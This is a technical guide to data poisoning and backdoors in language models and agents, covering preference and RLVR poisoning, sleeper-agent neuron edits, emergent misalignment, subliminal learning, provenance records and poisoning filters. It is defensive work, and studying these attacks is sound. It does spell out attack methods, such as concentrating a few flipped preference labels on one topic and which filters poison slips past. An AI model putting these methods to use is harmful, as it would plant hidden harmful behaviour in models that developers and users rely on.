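Developers train models on people's choices between competing answers in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that tampering with the comparisons could plant a backdoor through the reward model, so that a particular word made the finished model behave harmfully.

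Later experiments succeeded with small shares of poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) reviews work from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful backdoors through DPO, and attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. These percentages alone don't give the number of ratings an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses that number mathematically for both RLHF and DPO.

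The effect of poisoned preferences was log-linear on a benchmark called PoisonBench, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). If the term has its usual meaning, each doubling of the number of poisoned ratings adds about the same amount of effect, so each added rating does less harm than the one before.

The standard formula for a reward model shows why an overall error rate can hide the problem. If r is the score the reward model gives an answer, then

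P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons between an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, and honest raters choose the accurate one 90% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of accuracy. An attacker who flips 30 of the 9,000 accurate choices lowers the overall gap only to 2.16. But if all 30 come from a single topic with 40 comparisons, which honest raters had split 36 to 4, the split becomes 6 to 34. A reward model that can distinguish that topic from the others then learns a gap of about −1.7 there, which favours the inaccurate answer. A reviewer should therefore check how well raters agree on each topic, and how many of the topic's ratings came from the same person.

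### Rewarded tasks

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human ratings with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote. A correct checker seems harder to corrupt than human raters, who can be bribed or careless, but it tests only what the task specifies.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checkers unchanged and added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 tasks. The poisoned tasks linked the reward for a correct answer to harmful content, so a refusal earned nothing. The team tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. The models gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of triggered requests before training, and to 60% to 76% after training on the poisoned sets. Models trained on only the clean tasks stayed close to their starting rates, so the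 trigger alone didn't cause the increase.

Guo and colleagues summarise the effect as a 73% average increase in harmful responses. In their detailed results, the average rate rises from about 14% to 69%, or 55 percentage points, which is the safer figure to quote. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean-trained ones and solved about as many ordinary problems. A correct checker or a rising task score is therefore not evidence that a task set is clean. Someone has to read the tasks and work out which behaviour each one rewards.

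The evidence from self-modifying agents is weaker. These agents rewrite their own tools and directives to score better on a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), solutions could pass the benchmark's tests only if they contained a security flaw. With one underlying model, the best agent reproduced the flaw in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks, but this happened in only one of two runs. Agents built on another model didn't develop a tool that produced the flaw.

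### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Coding agents are a tempting target because they already have permission to run commands. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report by Minnich and colleagues from Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, describes how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. A team that fine-tunes its own agent therefore has to review both the training examples and the starting model, either of which it may have downloaded.

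The starting model is harder to review. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares the risk with the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents, in which attackers hid malicious code in software that many organisations trusted. People can inspect code, but they often treat datasets and model weights as black boxes.

A checkpoint can also carry a backdoor that didn't come from training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Even a complete and accurate record of the training data wouldn't reveal such an edit.

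Banerjee and Aarne gave direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because deleting weights or adding noise to them leaves obvious traces. That reasoning works for a developer who has logged every checkpoint and its error rate, but less well for someone who downloads a finished model without those logs, especially when the edit is so small. However, Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the unusual weights.

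### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A reviewer has strong reason not to accept a dataset with some bad examples, even if they all concern a subject the finished product will never handle. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as advising violence, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

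The effect didn't appear when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code, such as for a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. This makes review harder, because the same code can be harmless in one example and damaging in another.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in several other fields, and the effect was slightly stronger when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. Its strength also depended on the fraction of incorrect data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that both safety and technical performance dropped sharply when 10% of the fine-tuning data was wrong. The share of bad data is therefore a useful warning sign, as it is for other broad effects.

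The percentages don't transfer well from one study to another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each explanation of the effect comes from a different combination of code, data, models and training set-ups, and that researchers still don't know why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

It is also unclear whether a developer can undo the damage. *Persona Features* reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested similar remedies, including mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. The models passed standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. Both findings can be true because ordinary test questions wouldn't include such prompts. Betley and colleagues had already found higher rates of misalignment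 when they asked for answers in a code-like format. After removing or diluting bad data, a developer should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble that data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every example still isn't enough when another model wrote them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to over 60%, an effect the team calls subliminal learning.

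Misalignment spread in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the team had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct, harmless-looking solutions. Students trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

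Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. The core of it is short if the student learns by reducing squared error. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and learning the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about Jd, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that copies those outputs moves its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two movements is

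dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. The student is therefore pulled towards the teacher, or at worst not moved away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, the same movement means something different in each, and the argument no longer applies. In the experiments, the trait passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

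The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The LoRA explanation may not hold for commercial models, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. However, Draganov and colleagues report a modified version of the effect that worked whichever model had produced the data. A developer should still record which model wrote each generated example, and look most closely at data from a relative of the model it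 is training.

Training a model on a suspicious batch alone can also fail to reveal poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model that was instructed to answer in German. The lists were all written for users with the same name. The student never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others.

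A simple model may explain this. Let a be how strongly the student connects German with the number task, and b how strongly it connects German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the student learns only that a + b = 1. Training on these examples alone tends to connect German mostly with the task, and that connection has no effect when a user later asks for a story. The clean examples contain the task without German, so the student learns that a = 0, which leaves b = 1. The ordinary spam had the same effect in the toy filter.

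The effect doesn't always occur. In one run, a different model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Even so, a trial run is more informative if the developer mixes the suspicious batch with the clean data it intends to use.

### A checklist for adopting a dataset or checkpoint

1. Confirm who published it. Check that the account belongs to the organisation it names, and ask which base model, data and generating models went into the release. A confirmed identity doesn't rule out an attack, because in the case that Pallakonda and colleagues studied the publisher is the attacker.

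2. Pin the version. Record a fingerprint of the exact files under review and load only files that match it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such checksums, along with signed checkpoints, to stop anyone swapping in a poisoned model. Every update needs a new review.

3. Use a safe file format. Some model formats can run code as they load, so choose one that stores only numbers, scan the files before opening them, and read any accompanying scripts before running them. This protects against ordinary malware but not against poisoning, which Microsoft treats as a separate threat.

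4. Test it in isolation. Run an agent on a machine with no real passwords or customer data, and log what it does instead of relying on its own summary. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. It caught every harmful command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, or about 17 in every thousand. All the harmful commands were the same, however, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor handles others. Include the system prompt and answer format planned for the real product. Backdoor scanners can add to these tests but don't replace them.

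5. Compare it with the base model. Give both models the same tasks, and look for actions that only the downloaded one takes. Benchmark scores are a poor basis for this comparison, because the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents averaged within 0.6 points of their base model across 18 benchmarks. Compare the weights too, if the base model's are available. The weight audit that Pallakonda and colleagues tested also requires training a clean model with the publisher's recipe, which a model-hosting site could do but most users couldn't. For a dataset, fine-tune one copy of the base model with it and another without it, keeping the rest of the training mix the same.

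## Controlling where data comes from

A developer has the most control over a dataset before copying any of it, when refusing a source is still easy. After that, control depends on records of where each file came from, whether it has changed, who changed it and which models were trained on it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on this, *AI Data Security*. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its steps also suit a company that trains its own models.

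In working order, the records might look like this:

| Step | What the developer records | What it can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Supplier, who can write to the source, who approved it | Why the data is in the set |
| Collection | Address, time of copying, checksum of the raw file | Whether the file has changed since |
| Transformation | Program and version, checksums before and after | Which step altered a text |
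| Release | Version number, checksum of the whole set, signature | Whether this is the set the team approved |
| Training | Dataset version and the checkpoints trained on it | Which models learned from a bad file |

### Admitting a source

Checking data before admitting it matters because, as Sherman points out, access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoned training data. They keep outsiders away from stored files, but the files may already be poisoned when they arrive. Sherman's questions about suppliers come from the "know your customer" checks that banks and exporters carry out. A written policy can turn the answers into rules, such as refusing any source whose owner nobody can identify or accepting only a fixed amount of user feedback per account.

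Data from a source that passes vetting should still start in quarantine. In March 2026, NCSC-NZ and agencies from seven other countries added this step to their guidance on AI supply chains. They advise keeping outside data on isolated machines and scanning it automatically for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems.

Older datasets often lack the information a policy needs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found ambiguous or missing licensing and attribution details across widely used training sets. A language model can help guess a dataset's missing history, but it may invent details, so a guessed origin shouldn't count as a record.

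### A worked example of checksums and signatures

A checksum is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same 64. Suppose a curator finds a web page that consists of one sentence and adds it to a dataset. These are the first eight characters of the checksum for that sentence and for two later versions of the page:

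| Text of the page | Checksum begins | Downloader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 | Keep |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3 | Reject |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 | Reject |

The curator publishes the page's address and a checksum of its original contents. A year later, someone else buys the domain and changes "dog" to "cog" on the page. A downloader's program fetches the page, gets a different checksum and discards it. The program would also discard the page if the original owner had only added a full stop.

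This protection fails if the attacker can also edit the curator's list and put the new checksum there. A digital signature lets downloaders detect such an edit. The curator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. A program uses the private key to compute a signature for the list, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the list. An attacker who edits the list can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key. The downloader has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

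*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes using a Merkle tree to cover a huge dataset with one signature. A program computes a checksum for every sample, then a new checksum for each pair of checksums, and repeats this until only one, called the root, is left to sign. Each sample's checksum covers its label as well as its files, so flipping a single label changes the root. Proving that one sample belongs to a set of N takes about log₂ N checksums, or about 30 for a billion samples.

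Signatures don't protect against a dishonest or hacked curator, who could sign different lists for different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the lists in a public log, like the ones that record website certificates, so that downloaders can confirm they all received the same list. *Sentry* (2025) reports that existing checking tools can add significant overhead at the scale of current datasets and models, so it moves the checking to the graphics processors that do the training.

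### What a strict check costs

On real data, harmless changes like the added full stop are far more common than attacks. A strict check would have rejected 1.8 million images in Conceptual Captions that were still online. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of their ten datasets. Even 0.79% of Conceptual Captions is about 26,000 images, so the check would discard roughly 70 images for each one that an attacker with $1,000 could have replaced.

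Curators could keep more of the data by using a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on this kind of fingerprint, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture so that its fingerprint matches the original's. Storing the files would avoid the problem, but curators publish links because they don't want to store the files.

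The agencies recommend that curators regularly download their datasets again, inspect whatever has changed, and remove it or flag it for review. A developer could likewise inspect mismatched files instead of deleting them all. This saves data, but the guarantee no longer covers any changed files the developer keeps.

Checksums are also useless if nobody compares them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included checksums, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset compared them.

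Copies that other people store need checksums too. In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today, which keeps copies of web pages. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that their reasons included altered content and the site's use of its visitors' computers to attack a blog.

### Write access, logs and versions

Limiting who can change stored data reduces the number of accounts an attacker can usefully steal. English Wikipedia lets only fifteen volunteers edit the code that runs for every visitor. But a short list doesn't limit the damage that one powerful account can do. On 5 March 2026, during a security review, a Wikimedia Foundation employee accidentally loaded an old malicious script with such an account. The script spread, and administrators stopped all editing on Wikimedia's sites for about an hour. Teams that manage training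 data can reduce the risk of a similar accident by testing unfamiliar files and scripts from accounts that can't write to the real dataset.

Legitimate changes need records as well, because cleaning scripts rewrite almost every file. The NSA and its partners advise signing the original data, having each person sign the revisions they make, and storing every lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry in a database that only allows additions, though they concede that a developer may sometimes have to delete old material. In the pipeline that *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it, so data changed between two stages no longer matches its signature. The training program then checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The agencies also advise stopping training if the database fails its check, and auditing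 the whole database to find out what changed.

Standard tools tend to leave out the last link, from dataset to model. NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to keep an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a new format for such inventories, found that the common formats can hold checksums but have no systematic way to tie a dataset version to a particular model. A developer who uses one of these formats should add that link, because without it, a company that later finds a poisoned file could have to suspect every model it has trained.

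Trusting such a record still means trusting the developer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible for training, from mathematical proofs of which batches the training program actually used. Full proofs require a lot of computation, and several methods work only on tiny models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reduces the computation by checking a random sample of the training process, and its method can also prove that a developer did not use a given piece of data.

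### Random and delayed snapshots

With a source that anyone can edit, timing matters as much as integrity, since a checksum taken just after an act of vandalism preserves the vandalism. Copying the pages in random order helps because an attacker can't predict when a given page's turn will come. If volunteers take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit, and the copying takes a total time T, the share of articles safe from a single bad edit is about

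1 − Δ/T

Carlini and colleagues put Δ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia, so they estimated that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). If an edition's volunteers took 12 hours on average to remove a malicious edit, the same schedule would protect only half of its articles. The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit each time a volunteer removes it.

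The alternative is to hold each snapshot back while corrections arrive. Carlini and colleagues would accept only corrections from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good passages. Both defences are weakest on articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators.

Wikimedia has improved the integrity of its snapshots more visibly than their timing. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), a public task log, engineers add SHA-256 checksums to a new set of exports so that developers can confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, the page that offers the snapshots, does not mention a random order or a holding period.

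A developer with access to an article's revision history can impose its own delay by taking the newest version that stayed up for at least a day. If a busy article has no recent version that lasted that long, this rule will return old text. Other signals can help in that case. Wikimedia Enterprise's *New API Features April 2023* (2023) describes a data feed with a "Revert Risk" score for each revision and information about the editor's rights. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that such signals provide context and don't determine whether an edit is good.

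### Where the joint guidance falls short

The May 2025 guidance is sound on storage and transport, but less reliable on poison already in the data. It recommends adding clean training data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. Later results from Souly and colleagues contradict this for backdoors, although extra clean data should still dilute a general bias.

The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from drift in its input data, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. This distinction may help detect crude sabotage but not a backdoor, which leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

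The agencies want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. Buyers should ask for this certificate because it gives suppliers a reason to check their data, but it covers only what the supplier has found. The agencies also acknowledge that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

The 2026 follow-up cites the agencies' 2025 guidance as confirmation that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but that guidance describes research and general threats and documents no attacks.

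### What a valid record can't prove

A provenance record can show that data hasn't changed since a certain moment, but not that it was sound at that moment. If the page in the worked example had already contained "cog" when the curator found it, the downloader would accept the wrong sentence and reject the page after its owner corrected it.

In a related failure in May 2026, attackers released malicious versions of 42 software packages with valid signed provenance records. SLSA (2026), the project that sets the standard for those records, replied that the system that built the packages didn't meet its isolation requirements. That is a fair defence of the standard, but anyone who checked only the signatures would have accepted the packages. The reliability of a signature on a dataset likewise depends on the security of the system that produced it.

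How much a developer can authenticate depends on the source:

| Source | What a developer can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive | The supplier's identity and the exact files, if the supplier signs them | Whether the supplier checked the contents |
| Hired annotators | Which account submitted each item | Whether the person was honest |
| Wikimedia export | That the files match what Wikimedia published | Whether volunteers would have undone the latest edits |
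| List of links with checksums | That each file matches the curator's original | Whether the original was sound |
| Web crawl | That the stored copy hasn't changed since the crawl | Who wrote the text, and whether anyone tampered with it earlier |

Some images and videos on the open web carry content credentials, signed information about who made them and how they were edited. Most web text has no equivalent. A secure connection confirms which domain a page came from, but not who wrote the page or left a comment under it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the size of a change to a page does not show whether to trust it, and honest owners often rewrite their pages.

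The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. A hospital or bank fine-tuning a model can follow that advice. The developer of a general-purpose language model would lose much of its pretraining text if it did, so it has to accept pages it can't authenticate and judge them by their content.

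## Filtering a dataset before training

Once a developer has accepted data it can't authenticate, it can only examine the content before training and discard whatever looks poisoned. Every method of doing this relies on a guess about how poison differs from ordinary data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that without such a guess, a backdoor looks like any other pattern. Filters therefore tend to work best on the kind of poison their designers expected.

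A filter's recall is the share of poisoned items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Poisoned items are usually so rare that even when a filter does well on both measures, nearly all the items it flags can be clean.

### A worked example with 100 million documents

Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

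| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
| Clean documents | about 1 million | about 99 million |

Checking every flag by hand is impractical because only about one in 4,400 is correct. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need roughly eight years of full-time work, and might well overlook a poisoned one after thousands of harmless documents in a row.

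The developer can delete everything the filter flags without knowing which flags are correct. This removes 1% of the data, which may be acceptable, since ordinary curation discards far more. It leaves 25 poisoned documents. The gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100, though an attack that teaches another behaviour might need fewer.

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends heavily on the poison rate ε. With r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

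precision = rε / (rε + f(1 − ε))

In a post-training set of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag 189 examples, 90 of them poisoned. One person could read all 189 in an afternoon, so human review makes sense for post-training data, while pretraining data needs automatic deletion.

All of this assumes that the filter can detect the poison, but researchers measure recall on attacks they already know about. If the filter can't distinguish a new kind of poison from clean text, the developer will delete a million clean documents and only two or three of the 250 poisoned ones.

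Poison that reads like ordinary text will probably pass two such filters, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, deleting every document that either one flagged would leave only two or three poisoned documents and remove about 2% of the clean ones.

### Deduplication and quality rules

Curation pipelines usually start with fast filters that need little compute, so that the slower stages have less data to process. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes this arrangement. Developers run these filters to improve data quality, and any protection against poisoning is a side effect.

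Exact deduplication computes a checksum of each document's text and keeps one document per checksum. *CuraWeb* (2026) applied it to twelve years of Common Crawl and went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. To find near-copies, a program breaks each document into short runs of words, then divides the number of runs two documents share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two pages with 100 distinct runs each, 90 of them shared, score 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so a technique called MinHash gives each document a short summary that is likely to match those of similar documents, and the program compares only the likely matches in full. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a deduplication process of this kind that cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

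Deduplication reduces identical copies of a document to one, so it works against an attacker who publishes the same text 250 times but not against one who publishes 250 different documents. In the comment-section experiment by Graf and colleagues, adding document-level deduplication made no difference to how much of the planted text survived.

Quality rules drop pages from blocked sites and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. These rules catch poisoned text only if it looks like bad text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this on code from Poison Fountain, the activist campaign. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a public pipeline for curating code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The researchers conclude that such pipelines select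 documents by format and don't check whether the content is correct. They also found Poison Fountain's output in Common Crawl, an archive that developers use, though this doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on it.

Stricter rules also remove good text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that standard quality rules at their usual settings removed a substantial amount of high-quality technical writing. Beam's developers trained small classifiers to recognise technical documents and gave each subject area its own rules. The 1% lost in the worked example could also be concentrated in certain kinds of text, so a developer should look at a sample of it before deciding whether the loss is acceptable.

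### Comparing word frequencies

If an attacker gives every item with a certain word the same label, that word will go with that label far more often than chance would explain. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a filter that requires no model. For each word, a program counts the n items that contain it and works out the share p̂ of them that have a given label. It compares p̂ with p, the label's share in the whole dataset:

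z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

The program then removes the items in which the words with the most extreme scores appear together with the suspicious label.

In the toy spam filter's training set, half the messages are labelled "legitimate", including all 50 with the attacker's mark. The mark scores about 7, while a neutral word that also appears in 50 messages, 28 of them legitimate, scores only 0.8. But a genuine sign of spam, such as a word that appears in 2,000 messages, 1,400 of them spam, scores about −18, which is more extreme than the mark's score. In a balanced dataset, a word that always has the same label gets a score with a magnitude of roughly √n, where n is the number of messages containing it, so the mark stands out more as the attacker adds more samples.

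The published tests favoured the method in this respect because He and colleagues poisoned 20% of each dataset. On four text-classification tasks, the filter caught every poisoned sample whose trigger was an inserted word or sentence. When the trigger was a grammatical pattern, it missed up to 25.9% of the poisoned samples. When the filter counted sentence structures instead of words, it missed at most 10.6% of them.

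Pretraining text has no labels, so a developer would have to compare its word counts with those of a trusted reference corpus. New product names and slang would then stand out along with any triggers.

### Looking for outliers

An outlier filter scores each item by how unusual it is and removes the most unusual ones. For text, a common score is perplexity, which Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish in a model's output. In a dataset, it catches poison only if the text reads oddly, as gibberish and clumsy insertions do. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity scores from several language models to filter Hindi training data. The filter was only a partial defence, reducing the average attack success rate by 46.4% for triggers made of an uncommon word and by 44.1% for triggers made of a natural sentence.

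When a dataset pairs pictures with captions, a filter can also check whether the two agree. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses public models to turn every picture and caption into a list of numbers. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar pictures and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It then finds the ten most similar captions and compares their pictures in the same way. It also measures how often phrases recur and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the picture better. The filter removes pairs that rank as suspicious on several of these measures, using the data to decide how many.

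Across 19 attacks, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean items. But in one case, the filter removed 91% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test of that attack, deleting only the poison that the filter had found left a success rate of 79%, while deleting all the poison reduced it to 1.6%. The number of poisoned items left in the dataset is therefore a better guide to whether an attack will succeed than the percentage removed.

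The filter also missed one attack's poison at all four tested rates below 5%, and most realistic poison rates are far lower than that. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the items when they came from a single source and 20% when the sources were mixed, so developers can't use it to determine whether a dataset has been attacked.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. One such attack cut the filter's recall to 1%, but the changes this required also reduced the attack's success rate without filtering from 87% to 8%. Another attack kept more of its strength and succeeded 16% of the time after filtering.

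### Clustering a model's activations

Activation clustering, like several of the methods below, requires the developer to train a trial model on the suspect data and then discard it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned classifier can give a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to reach its answer.

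The program runs every training item through the trial model and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Working on one label at a time, it reduces the activations to about ten numbers per item and sorts the items into two clusters. It always finds two clusters, even in clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. The relative size of the clusters is one clue, since clean classes tended to split in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while in poisoned classes the smaller cluster usually contained just the poison. A more reliable test is to train another model without the suspicious cluster and have it classify those items. If it puts most of them in a different class from the one on their labels, the labels are probably forged.

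Chen and colleagues separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with nearly 100% accuracy when 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned. Clustering the raw images instead was only 58.6% accurate when 10% was poisoned. Their method also separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones perfectly when 10% of one class was poisoned. The method works only if the poisoned items form a distinct group and make up a minority of their class.

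### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for a single direction in the model's internal representations along which poisoned samples stand out. A trigger gives all the poisoned samples a shared feature. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that the model learns to rely on this feature, so its representations of poisoned samples align more with one another than with those of clean samples of the same class.

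For example, suppose a class has ten samples, two of them poisoned, and the trial model represents each sample with two numbers. Real models use hundreds or thousands.

| Samples | Representations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 4), (1, 6) | (−2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (2, 3), (2, 4), (2, 6), (2, 7) | (−1, −2), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 2) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (3, 4), (3, 6) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0 |
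| 2 poisoned | (7, 5), (7, 5) | (4, 0), (4, 0) | 16 |

1. Centre the representations. The average of all ten is (3, 5), so subtract that from each.

2. Find the direction of greatest variation. The average square of the first centred number is 4.4 and that of the second is 1.4. The two numbers don't rise or fall together in this example, so the direction v is simply (1, 0). In general, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds it.

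3. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction. If R is a sample's representation and R̄ is the average, the score is ((R − R̄) · v)². Here that is the square of the first centred number.

4. Remove the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in the class, and the method removes one and a half times that many. With a limit of two, it removes three samples, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

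Without the poisoned pair, these samples would vary more in their second number than in their first, so the poison itself creates the direction used to detect it. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the poisoned average lies a distance d from the clean average, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. In the example, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 of the total variance of 4.4 along that line.

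The smaller the share, the further away the poison has to be. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates almost all the poison from the clean data if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At a poison rate of 10%, this requires a distance of about 8 standard deviations, and at 5% about 11. The condition is enough to guarantee success but isn't necessary. In the example, d² is 25 and the formula asks for 52.5, yet the method worked. Even so, with 250 poisoned documents among 100 million the formula asks for about 1,500 standard deviations. A developer would do better to run the method separately on each source or topic, where any poison would make up a larger share.

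The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of them, and after retraining, the backdoor's success rate was usually at most about one percentage point higher than in a model trained on clean data. The worst reported run left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures behind, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The method failed when applied to the raw pictures, because natural variation obscured the trigger.

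It has done much worse on text. He and colleagues compared their word counts with the two methods that use activations, with 20% of each dataset poisoned:

| | Word counts | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison missed, inserted word | 0% | 0% to 100% | 51% to 69% |
| Poison missed, inserted sentence | 0% | 3% to 100% | 65% to 77% |
| Poison missed, grammatical pattern | 1% to 26% | 1% to 99% | 56% to 81% |
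| Clean samples wrongly removed | 0% to 27% | 4% to 47% | 21% to 50% |

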